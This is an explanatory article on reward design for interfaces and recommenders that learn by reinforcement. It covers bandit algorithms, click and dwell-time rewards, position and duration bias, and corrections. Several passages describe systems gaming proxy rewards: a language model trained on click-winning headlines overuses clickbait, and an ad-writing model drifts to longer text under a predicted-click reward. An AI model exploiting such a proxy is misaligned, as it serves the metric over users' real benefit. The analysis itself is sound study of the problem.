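# Reward Design for Interfaces That Learn by Reinforcement: Clicks, Dwell Time and the Alternatives

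## What does a learning interface do, and what is it rewarded for?

An adaptive interface automatically changes its layout, content or timing for a user. Early versions followed hand-written rules, such as moving the most-used command to the top of the menu. Most adaptive menus still work roughly that way, according to *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Leiva and colleagues, 2021). Such rules require a designer to foresee every situation. The usual alternative is the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to two random groups of visitors and keeps the one that performs better. Each test takes days or weeks and normally selects one version for everybody.

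An interface that uses reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The software tries an arrangement, converts the user's reaction into a number called the reward, and shifts towards arrangements that scored well. The reward is its only evidence of which arrangement was right, so whoever chooses the reward in effect chooses what the interface will get good at. The reward is usually a click or the time the user spends afterwards.

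### The loop on a shop's product page

*What If Your Page Layout Could Learn?* (Eisinger, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) gives an insider's account of a system of this kind that the American retailer Target runs. The system works on product pages that shoppers reach through a search engine or social media. Each page has several carousels, which are sideways-scrolling strips of recommended products, and the software sets the position of each carousel.

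In each turn of the loop, the software observes the context, a list of numbers $x$ that describes the shopper and the product on the page. It then picks carousels for the page, logs how the shopper reacts, and updates its estimates before the next shopper arrives.

The picking is done by LinUCB, a standard algorithm that gives every carousel $a$ a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \theta_a^{\top} x + \alpha \sqrt{x^{\top} A_a^{-1} x}$$

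The first term is the predicted reward, a weighted sum of the context features, with weights $\theta_a$ that the algorithm fits separately for each carousel from past reactions. The second term measures the uncertainty of that prediction. The matrix $A_a$ grows each time carousel $a$ appears, so the term is large for a carousel that few similar shoppers have seen and shrinks as data come in. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The algorithm fills the slot with the highest-scoring carousel, so one with a mediocre record can still be chosen if it has rarely been shown. This is called exploration. Without it, a good carousel that did poorly by chance in its first few appearances could never be shown again.

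Target's team calls this a learning system for the "next click". The software tried many arrangements in the first couple of days and began to settle soon after. On grocery pages, it mostly put close substitutes for the product in the top slot, while clothing pages showed more variety. A carousel of items that other shoppers had viewed in the same session moved up from much lower on the page.

Eisinger and colleagues report three gains over a fixed layout: a statistically significant rise in click-through rate (clicks divided by showings), more items added to carts, and an estimated 50 million dollars of extra demand that Target attributes to the carousels. These are the company's own figures, from the team that built the system. They are decent evidence that the loop raises what it measures. None of them directly measures whether shoppers ended up with things they were glad to own, though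 adding an item to a cart is at least more deliberate than clicking.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built a loop similar to Target's at Microsoft as a general-purpose service, described in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016). Its steps are explore, log, learn and deploy. In one of the paper's running examples, a news site chooses its top article, and the reward is whether the reader clicks on it.

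They also stress a difficulty that ordinary machine learning does not have. If a program guesses "cat" for a photo labelled "dog", the label can be used to check any other guess it could have made, but a click gives feedback only on the article that was shown. There is no way to find out whether a group of readers would click more on a sports story than a political one unless the site sometimes shows them both. Their service therefore randomises some of its choices and records the probability $p$ with which it made each one. A complete log entry contains the context, the action, the reward and $p$.

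### State, action, policy, reward, discount factor

Reinforcement learning theory uses a few terms, and Todi and colleagues show how they apply to an interface, using a phone's home screen as an example.

The state is the situation in which the software has to act. On the phone it covers the present arrangement of icons and also the user, including how well that user knows the arrangement. The software can see the icons but has to guess at the person. An action is a change it can make, such as moving an icon, and leaving everything alone is an action too. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the system knows to an action. The reward is the number that comes back after the action, and the software's task is to find the policy that collects the most of it:

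$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. A click ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a click now with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

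Small differences in $\gamma$ therefore matter a lot. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023), a paper on podcast recommendations at Spotify, notes that two earlier reinforcement-learning recommenders used 0.4 (for news) and 0.9 (for products). At 0.4, a reward three recommendations ahead keeps only about 6% of its value, so later rewards have little effect on what the system recommends.

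Target's algorithm is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine because each option is like an arm to pull. A contextual bandit picks one action per visit based on the context, collects the immediate reward and ignores any effect on later visits. Full reinforcement learning treats a user's visits as a sequence in which one action can change how well later ones work.

A notification may get a click today but irritate the user into switching notifications off next week. A bandit scores it as a success. A full reinforcement learner can count the lost clicks against it, as long as $\gamma$ is high enough and there are enough data to connect the two events. The second condition is hard to meet. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health, and they say that recommendation algorithms are "almost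 invariably trained to optimize short-term metrics". Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Impatient Bandits* that the full long-term reward may take several weeks to arrive, which slows learning.

How far ahead a system looks and what it counts as reward are separate decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* (Yan, 2021) describes a Netflix bandit that chooses which picture to display for a film or series. This learner is short-sighted, but its reward goes beyond the click, because it is the number of minutes the viewer then plays. *Intelligent Front-End Personalization* (Rajhans, 2026) describes a full reinforcement learner that reorders the cards on a dashboard, but its reward is still clicks and dwell time, the time a user's attention stays on an item after opening it. Raising $\gamma$ gets more clicks over a longer period but doesn't change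 what the system counts as reward.

### What the interface can change, and what it can log

Interfaces most often adapt the order of items, as with Target's carousels and Rajhans's cards. Layout and density come next. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for the Intelligent Adaptation of User Interfaces*, Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2024) gave their software fourteen actions: setting a list or a grid of two to five columns, a light or dark theme, one of three font sizes, or one of three levels of on-screen detail, and doing nothing. Even these few options make 90 possible designs. They tested the system only on simulated users. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017), from Amazon, treats a landing page as several separate choices, including the image, the wording and the background colour.

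A learning interface can also choose when to send a notification and whether the next video starts by itself. These are the more contentious choices. The South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) lists autoplay and push notifications as addictive features, along with infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations.

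Rajhans's system records clicks, how far the user scrolls, dwell time and the use of filters. Commercial apps record more. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with twelve kinds of feedback for each video, including clicks, likes, additions to favourites and viewing time.

Their description of the app also shows that a screen's design determines which signals exist. On one Kuaishou screen, the user scrolls through two columns of thumbnails and taps one to watch it, so the click is the critical sign of interest. On the app's most used screen, each video starts by itself, so there is nothing to click and viewing time has to serve as the signal instead. Turning on autoplay therefore changes both the user's experience and what the team can reward.

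### Why the reward is a stand-in

A well-meaning designer would like to reward user utility, which is how much the user benefits by their own considered judgement. Todi and colleagues call it latent, meaning that it exists but the system can't observe it directly, and they consider it very hard to estimate from clicks or viewing time. It also varies with the user's experience, since a rearrangement that helps a beginner may seriously hinder somebody who knows the old layout by heart.

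Designers cannot measure value directly, so they optimise a proxy that they can measure. The usual proxies are engagement signals, such as logged clicks, watches and return visits, which count as evidence of interest. People do tend to click on things they want, but they also act for other reasons. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a study carried out on Twitter, note that a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it just to find out what it is about, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They suggest treating value as a hidden variable $V$ and estimating the probability that $V = 1$ given what the user did, $P(V = 1 \mid \text{behaviours})$. A "like" is then stronger evidence of value than a click, but neither measures it directly.

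*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) distinguishes engagement from utility in its mathematical model of a recommender. Engagement goes up by one whenever the user picks any of the recommended items, while utility goes up by the value the user gets from the choice. An item that is barely better than nothing therefore adds as much to engagement as one the user values highly.

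A loose proxy may do little harm while people only look at it. But under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once it is optimised. How bad this gets depends on the error between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if very large errors are common enough relative to variation in the goal, optimising the measure harder becomes useless or even harmful.

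### An invented example: the top slot of a news app

This example and its numbers are invented. A news app has three options for the single slot at the top of its screen. Option A is a teasing headline on a thin story, option B is a plain headline on a short, useful article, and option C is a picture gallery that plays automatically once opened. The "Satisfied" column shows whether the reader, on reflection, would call the time well spent, but the app has no data on this.

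| Per 100 showings | Clicks | Seconds per click | Share of clickers satisfied | Total seconds | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: teasing headline | 10 | 20 | 20% | 200 | 2 |
| B: plain headline, useful article | 6 | 40 | 80% | 240 | 4.8 |
| C: autoplaying gallery | 4 | 150 | 30% | 600 | 1.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first three. A's 10 clicks at 20 seconds each total 200 seconds, and 20% of 10 clickers is 2 satisfied users.

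Suppose the app runs a simple bandit with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. On 90% of visits it shows the option with the best click record so far, and on the other 10% it picks one of the three options at random. Once A has a clear lead, the next 3,000 visits will include, on average, 2,800 showings of A and 100 each of B and C. The log will hold about 280 clicks on A, 6 on B and 4 on C from those visits.

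The recorded probabilities let the app's owners ask what would have happened under a policy they never ran. Agarwal and colleagues use this estimate of a policy's average reward:

$$\text{estimate}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}\, r_t}{p_t}$$

In words: keep only the visits on which the policy $\pi$ would have done what the app actually did, and divide each reward by the probability of that choice, so that rare choices count for more. For the policy "always show B", each showing of B had a probability of 1 in 30, so each of the 6 clicks counts as 30. That makes 180, and 180 divided by 3,000 visits is 0.06, which is B's true click rate. (With only 6 clicks behind it, a real estimate would be shaky.)

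If the log also holds reading times, the owners can redo the calculation with seconds instead of clicks, without showing readers anything new. C then comes first, with 6 seconds per showing against 2.4 for B and 2 for A. So the interface would fill the slot with A if rewarded for clicks and with C if rewarded for time. B satisfies more than twice as many readers as A and four times as many as C, but it doesn't come first under either reward. More data of the same kind would not change this, because the log doesn't record whether readers were satisfied.

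## What does an interface learn when clicks are the reward?

Clicks became the default reward for practical reasons. Visitors produce them in huge numbers at no extra cost, they arrive within seconds, and each one is tied to a particular item on a particular screen, so the software can credit the choice that led to it. The older method in search engines was to pay experts to judge results. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that this is infeasible for cases such as searching one person's own files, and that an expert has to guess what the searcher meant. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) adds that clicks reflect more than whether a page's meaning matches the query. They also reflect its authority, its usefulness and its attractiveness, the last of which causes problems when clicks are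 the reward.

### LinUCB and the Yahoo front page

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, the algorithm behind Target's carousels. The software chose among news articles, again showing the one with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty bonus. For each article $a$, it stores a matrix $A_a$, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector $b_a$, which starts at zero. It predicts reward using the weights $\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$, a linear fit to past clicks.

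After each visit with context $x$, the software sets $r = 1$ for a click and $r = 0$ otherwise. It then updates the parameters only for the article $a$ that it showed: $A_a \leftarrow A_a + x x^{\top}$ and $b_a \leftarrow b_a + r x$.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the context is just the number 1 for everybody. After $n$ showings, an article's score is then

$$\frac{\text{clicks}}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

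With $\alpha = 1$, an article with 1,000 clicks from 9,999 showings scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. One with 6 clicks from 99 showings scores 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, so it is shown next despite its lower click rate. If its click rate stays at 6%, its score falls to 0.11 after about 400 showings, and the first article is shown again.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB offline by replaying a log from the main story slot of Yahoo's front page. In May 2009 Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles there to a random slice of visitors. As in the news-app estimate, the team kept only the visits on which LinUCB picked the article Yahoo had shown, and the algorithm learned from those. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) gives a pool of about 20 articles for the same page, so this method keeps roughly one event in 20. That left enough data because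 the log had 4.7 million events for tuning and about 36 million for the test.

LinUCB got 1.795 times as many clicks as random choice. A simple bandit that used no information about the visitor, like the one in the news-app example, got 1.596 times as many, so LinUCB's gain over it was 12.5%. A rule given every article's overall click rate in advance reached only 1.615, which suggests that most of that 12.5% gain came from matching articles to readers. With only 1% of the data to learn from, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles beat the simple bandit by 20%.

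Li and colleagues name "maximizing user satisfaction in the long run" as a goal, but they used clicks as the reward, and the improvement they reported was in clicks. Yahoo's human editors had chosen every article in the pool, which probably limited how many clicks misleading headlines could attract. Many later systems have no such filter.

### What else a click records

Position is the best-studied influence. Joachims and colleagues split the chance of a click into two parts:

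$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user looks at position } k) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{user looks})$$

On a live search engine for scientific articles, the result in position 21 had an estimated chance of being looked at of about 12% of the top result's. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) note in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* that users also click on high-ranked results because they trust the ranking.

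Users also decide whether to click before they see the content, so their clicks depend on what the headline or thumbnail promises. The clearest data come from Upworthy, an American publisher that ran 32,487 experiments between 2013 and 2015, showing random groups of visitors different headlines or images for the same article. As *LOLA* (2024) observes, the article itself could not affect these clicks. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) gives an example where two headlines for one article on the death penalty drew 19 clicks from 3,017 showings and 26 from 2,974. Sudhir presents this as a 38% gain from framing, but with so few clicks the difference could easily be due to chance.

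Some clicks are accidental. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) attributes them mostly to poor or even malicious mobile page design that puts ads next to things people want to tap. To filter them out, advertising companies often discard clicks when the user leaves the ad's page within a few seconds.

A click can also mean that there was nothing better on the screen. Hager and colleagues say that clicks depend partly on the surrounding items. The best of ten poor headlines may get as many clicks as the best of ten good ones, and each click earns the same reward of 1 in both cases.

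### How the learner amplifies these influences

A learning interface that misinterprets its click log acts on the mistake, and its actions affect the clicks it logs next, whereas an analyst who makes the same mistake writes a wrong report.

Suppose two items are equally good, and each gets a click from 10% of the people who look at it. Everybody looks at the top slot, and 40% look at the lower one. Per 100 visits, the top item gets 10 clicks and the lower one gets 4. A learner that ranks by raw clicks keeps whichever item started on top in that slot, and the gap in total clicks widens every day.

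Accidental taps and weak competition also inflate an item's click record. A card beside the close button gets stray taps, so the software shows it there more often and it gets more of them. An item first shown alongside weak alternatives gets more clicks than it would have against better ones, and later displaces better items.

*Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes a "vicious spiral" in which a model trained on clicks learns to rely on titles and cover images, because those caused the clicks. The model then recommends more items with attractive covers and disappointing content, and the clicks on them become its next training data.

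Exploration through random showings can reveal that an item did well only because of luck or its position. It doesn't correct for the effect of a teasing headline, which gets clicks from randomly chosen readers too.

### What inverse propensity weighting can and can't fix

The standard correction for position is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that the user looked at the place where it happened. (The estimate for "always show B" in the news-app example used the same division, but there $p$ was the software's chance of choosing an option.) Joachims and colleagues score a new ranking system $S$ on $n$ logged searches like this:

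$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{y \text{ clicked in search } i} \frac{\text{rank of } y \text{ under } S}{p_{k}}$$

Here $k$ is the original position of the clicked result $y$, and $p_k$ is the chance that a user looks there. A lower score is better because it means $S$ puts the clicked results nearer the top. In the example of two equal items, the lower item's 4 clicks each count as 1/0.4 = 2.5, for a total of 10, which removes the higher item's unfair advantage. To estimate $p_k$, the team swapped the top result with a randomly chosen lower one in some searches and measured how far the top result's click rate fell after the move.

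In simulations where a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results, the corrected learner kept improving with more clicks and approached the quality of a system trained on a full set of human ratings. The uncorrected learner hardly improved, because its error came from bias, and more data reduces only random error.

The method tolerates noisy clicks only if users who have looked at a result are more likely to click on it when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Clickbait breaks that condition. In the news app, the teasing headline A draws more clicks than the useful article B. Both appear in the same slot, so the correction divides their clicks by the same number and A still scores higher.

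Large-scale evidence is less encouraging than the simulations. Hager and colleagues tested six correction methods on click logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The methods reliably improved predictions of what users would click, but they didn't consistently improve the ranking as judged by experts. This shows that a system can get better at predicting clicks without getting better at finding relevant pages. Users may still have benefited, since experts can misjudge what users want.

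Wang and colleagues tried to remove the headline's own effect on clicks. Their model predicts a user's response to an item from everything known about it, then subtracts an estimate of how much the title or cover alone would have attracted that user. They tested it on clicks followed by a positive sign, such as a like or finishing the video. A standard measure of ranking quality rose by 11% on TikTok data and 7% on news data, while a form of propensity weighting did worse than ordinary training on both. The gains were modest in absolute terms. On TikTok, the share of the top ten recommendations that matched such a click rose from 2.6% to 2.7%.

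### Why more data doesn't help

The news app illustrates the problem. Suppose it shows only A and B, equally often, and then settles on whichever has more clicks. The chance that A is ahead is about 85% after 100 showings of each, 98% after 400, and over 99.9% after 1,000.

B satisfies 4.8 readers per 100 showings and A satisfies 2. If the app settles on one after showing each 100 times, it will then satisfy about 2.4 readers per 100 on average across runs. If it waits for 1,000 showings of each, it will satisfy 2.0. More data makes the outcome slightly worse because the app chooses B only through sampling error, which becomes less likely as data accumulates.

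### How bad is clickbait in practice?

In Wang and colleagues' data, only 39% of clicks on TikTok videos ended with the user finishing the video, liking it or saving it as a favourite. On the news site, 69% of clicks led to more than 30 seconds of reading. Users can be satisfied without doing any of these things, so the figures understate satisfaction. Still, a click reward counts every click as an equal success.

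People found clickbait by this kind of trial and error before any algorithm did. According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Upworthy and its rivals arrived at the style through rigorous online experiments, and it worked so well that Facebook changed its ranking in 2016 to limit it. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from the Upworthy tests and found that negative wording and mentions of group identity each add to the clicks a headline gets.

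Software trained on the same data learns the style quickly. Sudhir describes fine-tuning a language model to prefer whichever Upworthy headline had won more clicks. The model used clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as often, overused a few words and dropped many rarer ones. ScienceBlog reported that readers found headlines from models trained this way catchy but suspicious. Sudhir got better headlines by having a language model propose reasons one headline had beaten another, checking those reasons against the test data, and training on the ones that held up. The click data contained useful information, but training on the winners alone mostly taught the model to write clickbait.

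*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a milder case, in which developers trained an ad-writing model using predicted click-through rate as the reward. The model drifted towards longer text, so they had to add a length penalty. The predictor picked the better of two ads only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best recent evidence on readers comes from *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026), an experiment in which 149 freelance writers were paid to summarise research articles. Some could earn a bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and others if a reader clicked to learn more. The click bonus raised the click rate from 20% to 25%. It made the summaries less informative but no less accurate, and people who saw only a summary scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on the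 questions. Those who clicked through learned more, so the overall loss of knowledge was small.

The writers in this experiment were human, although Serra-Garcia found similar results with summaries by an older language model, GPT-3.5. A bandit would also have recorded a reward of 0 for the three quarters of readers who never clicked, including those who had already learned what they needed from a good summary.

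Other findings are more reassuring. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, analysed 8,977 headline experiments and found that vagueness increases clicks only up to a point. When an article's headlines were already vague, a more concrete one did better, so a click reward doesn't push headlines towards saying nothing at all. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, found that reading clickbait headlines had no effect on trust in the media, polarisation or how much people remembered. There is fairly good evidence for wasted clicks and thinner information, but only weak evidence that clickbait does deeper harm.

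### Where a click is enough

Clicks are a good reward for ordering familiar menu commands, where the problems seen in news and video mostly don't arise. Somebody who opens a menu to print a document and clicks "Print" has almost finished the task. They already know what the command does, so the label can't oversell it. Joachims and colleagues' condition also holds easily, because a user who sees both commands is far more likely to click on the one they want. The main remaining bias is position, which weighting can deal with.

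The defence is weaker for commands the user has never tried. A user may click a button labelled "Enhance", like a headline, because of what the words lead them to expect, so one click doesn't show that they liked the result. The reward also ignores effort, since a click on "Print" earns 1 whether the user found it at once or hunted for ten seconds. That matters most to the experienced users whom Todi and colleagues worry about, who know the old layout by heart. If the software moves "Share" to where "Print" used to be, some of them will click it out of habit, and the software will count those clicks as evidence that "Share" belongs there.

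## What does dwell time measure, and when does it mislead?

Rewarding dwell time is the usual remedy for clickbait. A reader who opens a teasing headline and leaves after three seconds has given the page hardly any attention, so a reward based on dwell time is almost zero for that visit. But dwell time is harder to measure than clicks, and a long stay has more than one possible explanation.

### How to time a reader

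A site can time its readers from the browser or from its own server's log. The browser produces a "focus" event when a page comes to the front and a "blur" event when the user switches to another tab or window, and a small script can report both. Yi, Hong and colleagues at Yahoo (2014), in *Beyond Clicks*, add up the stretches between each focus and the next blur. Here is an invented visit:

| Time | What the reader does | Event |
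|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Opens an article | Focus |
| 10:00:40 | Switches to email | Blur |
| 10:03:10 | Comes back to the article | Focus |
| 10:03:30 | Leaves for another story on the same site | Blur |

The reader had the article in front of them for 40 + 20 = 60 seconds. The server log contains only the two page requests, at 10:00:00 and 10:03:30, so the dwell time estimated from it is 210 seconds. If the reader had closed the browser instead of opening another story, the log would have no second request to estimate from. This is a problem because people who have found what they wanted often leave.

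Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*, tested how much the way dwell time is measured affects predictions of satisfaction. They took 3,204 clicks on search results from users of a Microsoft browser toolbar. Human judges had labelled half of the clicks as satisfied. The researchers measured the dwell time for each click in three ways and trained a program to predict the label from that time alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

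| Timing method | Mean, satisfied clicks | Mean, dissatisfied clicks | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server: until the next click or query on the search engine | 265 s | 179 s | 57% |
| Browser: until the user left the page | 72 s | 68 s | 51% |
| Trail: browser time on the page plus pages reached through its links | 287 s | 155 s | 60% |

The more accurate clock for the page itself was nearly useless as a sign of satisfaction. A good search result is often a gateway, which the user leaves quickly by following a link to what they were after. The server's cruder estimate includes that onward reading, along with any time spent on email, and so it did better by accident. (The toolbar also counted time when the page was open but nobody was looking at it. Focus and blur events would have removed some of that.)

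The standard deviation is larger than the mean in every case in the table, so a few very long visits can change the averages a lot.

### Comparing like with like

People spend different amounts of time on a phone and on a desktop computer, and on an article and a slideshow, whatever they think of the content. Yi and colleagues correct for this by asking how unusual a visit was for its device and type of content. If $t$ is the dwell time, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln t$ for visits of the same kind $c$, then

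$$z = \frac{\ln t - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad t' = \exp(\mu_{\text{article}} + \sigma_{\text{article}}\, z)$$

The first step measures how far the visit's length is from what is typical for its kind. The second converts that distance into the number of seconds an equally unusual visit to an ordinary article would have lasted, which puts all visits on a common scale. Taking logarithms keeps a few very long visits from dominating.

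In the news app, a visit to gallery C lasted 150 seconds, against 40 for the useful article B and 20 for A, the article with the teasing headline. Suppose 150 seconds is typical of galleries on this app and 25 seconds is typical of articles. Visits to C are typical for a gallery, so $z = 0$ and each counts as 25 seconds, the typical time for an article. A and B are articles, so their visits still count as 20 and 40 seconds. Per 100 showings, A now earns 200 seconds, B 240 and C 100, so the app picks B.

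But the correction assumes that differences in dwell time between kinds of content don't reflect differences in value. That is reasonable if galleries collect time only because they play automatically. If readers get more from a long investigation than from a weather bulletin, normalising by type removes a difference the app should keep.

### The 30-second rule

Search engines have long used a simpler fix, counting a click as satisfied if the user stayed at least 30 seconds. Kim and colleagues trace the rule to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005). That study put an instrumented browser in a workplace and asked people to rate the pages they visited. Its best models for a single page combined clicks, time spent on the search results page and how the user left, rather than relying on time alone.

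In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (2014), Kim's team tested how well dwell time predicts satisfaction on the same 3,204 clicks. Two judges looked at the query, the searcher's previous and next queries, and the page, then rated the searcher's satisfaction with each click on a five-point scale. The top two points counted as satisfied, and a third judge settled disagreements. The labels are therefore other people's estimates of the searcher's satisfaction, which is a real weakness, though the judges didn't see the dwell times.

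A fixed dwell-time threshold can misclassify clicks in both directions. A 30-second rule counts a searcher who looked up "abdominal aortic aneurysm" as satisfied because they spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, but the judges marked the click as dissatisfied. The rule counts another searcher, who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm, as dissatisfied because they spent only 19 seconds on an easy page, although they were satisfied.

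Raw dwell time does little better in the wider results. A classifier that could choose its own cut-offs, using only the server's estimate, reached the 57% in the table. Before the team balanced the sample, 83% of clicks were satisfied. If the classifier's error rates held in that original mix, about 87% of the clicks it accepted would be satisfied, so the filter removes some bad clicks but also discards almost half of the good ones.

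A model that used the topic, the reading level and some facts about the query, but no dwell time, was right 74% of the time. Adding the raw dwell time in seconds made no significant difference. When Kim and colleagues gave the model features that compared each dwell time with the times expected for that kind of page, accuracy rose to 81%. Some of those features describe only the page's expected times, so dwell time itself may not account for all of the improvement. Still, this is decent evidence that dwell time is informative mainly when compared with what is normal for the page.

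To find out what dwell times are normal, the team took another 104,000 clicks and treated a click as dissatisfied if the user then reworded the query. On easy pages, clicks were more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied after about 160 seconds. This took about 175 seconds on moderate pages and more than 200 on difficult ones. These times are far longer than 30 seconds, but they aren't suitable for use as they stand, because the labels are crude and the sample had equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. Most clicks in real traffic are satisfied, so the times would be shorter.

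*Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction*, a study of logs from a large search engine, found that the behavior of satisfied searchers also varies from person to person, and that models fitted to individuals or groups of users predicted satisfaction better than one model for everybody.

### The first few seconds count most

Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, studied when people leave a page. They borrowed a tool that engineers use to study when machines break down, and treated leaving as the breakdown. Their data covered 205,873 web pages with at least 10,000 visits each. The Weibull distribution they fitted to each page gives this rate of leaving at time $t$, among visitors who are still there:

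$$h(t) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}$$

The scale $\lambda$ is the time by which about 63% of visitors have left. The shape $k$ determines how the rate of leaving changes over time. At $k = 1$ the rate is constant. Above 1, visitors become more likely to leave as time passes, and below 1 they become less likely to.

$k$ was below 1 on 98.5% of the pages, and $\lambda$ was at most 70 seconds on 80% of them. With $\lambda = 70$ and an illustrative $k$ of 0.7, the share of remaining visitors who leave per second falls from about 2.2% at five seconds to 1.0% at one minute and 0.65% at five minutes.

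Liu and colleagues call this "screen-and-glean" because people first check whether a page is worth reading, then settle down to read if they decide it is. The effect was weaker on entertaining pages. The curve doesn't prove that each person behaves this way, since a mixture of visitors who were never interested and visitors who were always going to read would also produce a falling rate. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a reward. Under either one, the difference between 2 seconds and 20 is good evidence of whether the page suited the visitor, while the difference between 200 and 218 is very weak evidence. A reward that adds up raw seconds treats the two differences as equal.

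The pattern doesn't carry over to every medium. Vasiloudis, Vahabi and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming*, fitted the same curve to about four million listening sessions on a music service. They found that the chance of leaving held steady or fell as the session went on for only 44% of listeners. Somebody who puts on music for a train journey stops when the train arrives, so the session's length reveals little about the songs.

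### Why YouTube moved from clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's software recommended videos to maximise clicks. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, views shot up, but users were hopping from one video to the next. Somebody searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The software counted that click as a success, even though the user was still looking for the footage.

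On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations, and daily views fell by about 20%. The number of visitors held steady, and watch time rose. The company extended the change to its search results that October and summed up the effect in *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* (2012) as "less clicking, more watching".

In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube (2012) said that it rewarded videos for lengthening the whole viewing session, including time spent on whatever the viewer watches next. It told creators that shortening a video so that people watch a larger share of it wouldn't help, and that padding one out might backfire because viewers get bored.

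The company also wrote that people watching more YouTube "signals to us that they're happier". Its evidence was mostly that watch time had risen after it began to optimise watch time. The change very probably helped people who had been clicking on misleading thumbnails, but a longer session is weak evidence of a happier viewer, and it also leaves more room for advertisements. YouTube later qualified the claim in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), where its engineering head, Cristos Goodrow, wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos. By then the company was also using surveys to estimate which viewing time people valued.

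### Longer videos collect more seconds

Watch time favours longer videos, a problem known as duration bias. A viewer can spend ten minutes on a ten-minute video, but only fifteen seconds on a fifteen-second clip unless they replay it. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) documented this bias on Kuaishou, a short-video app. Over 11 months in which the app aimed for more watch time, its recommendations shifted steadily towards longer videos. The shift reinforces itself, because the model then trains on more data about long videos and gets better at predicting them.

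Paying for the percentage watched instead would tip the scale the other way, because a short clip is easier to finish. Zhan and colleagues compare videos of similar length. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the training data into groups by video length. (Thirty groups worked best. With a hundred, each had too little data.)
2. Within each group, replace every watch time $w$ with its rank $\hat\Phi_k(w)$, the share of views in group $k$ that were no longer than $w$.
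3. Train one model $h$ to predict that rank for any user and video.
4. When a user arrives, convert the predicted rank back into seconds with $\hat\Phi_k^{-1}$, and sort the candidates by seconds.

Step 4 limits what the method can do for users. Suppose the model predicts that a user will watch a 15-second clip for longer than 80% of viewers watch clips of that length, which comes to 14 seconds. It also predicts that the user will watch a two-minute video for longer than only 40% of viewers watch videos of that length, which comes to 35 seconds. The two-minute video still ranks first because its predicted watch time is longer. The method stops long videos from distorting the predictions, but the app still rewards seconds watched, which favors long videos. Ranking by the output of step 3 would reward relative interest instead.

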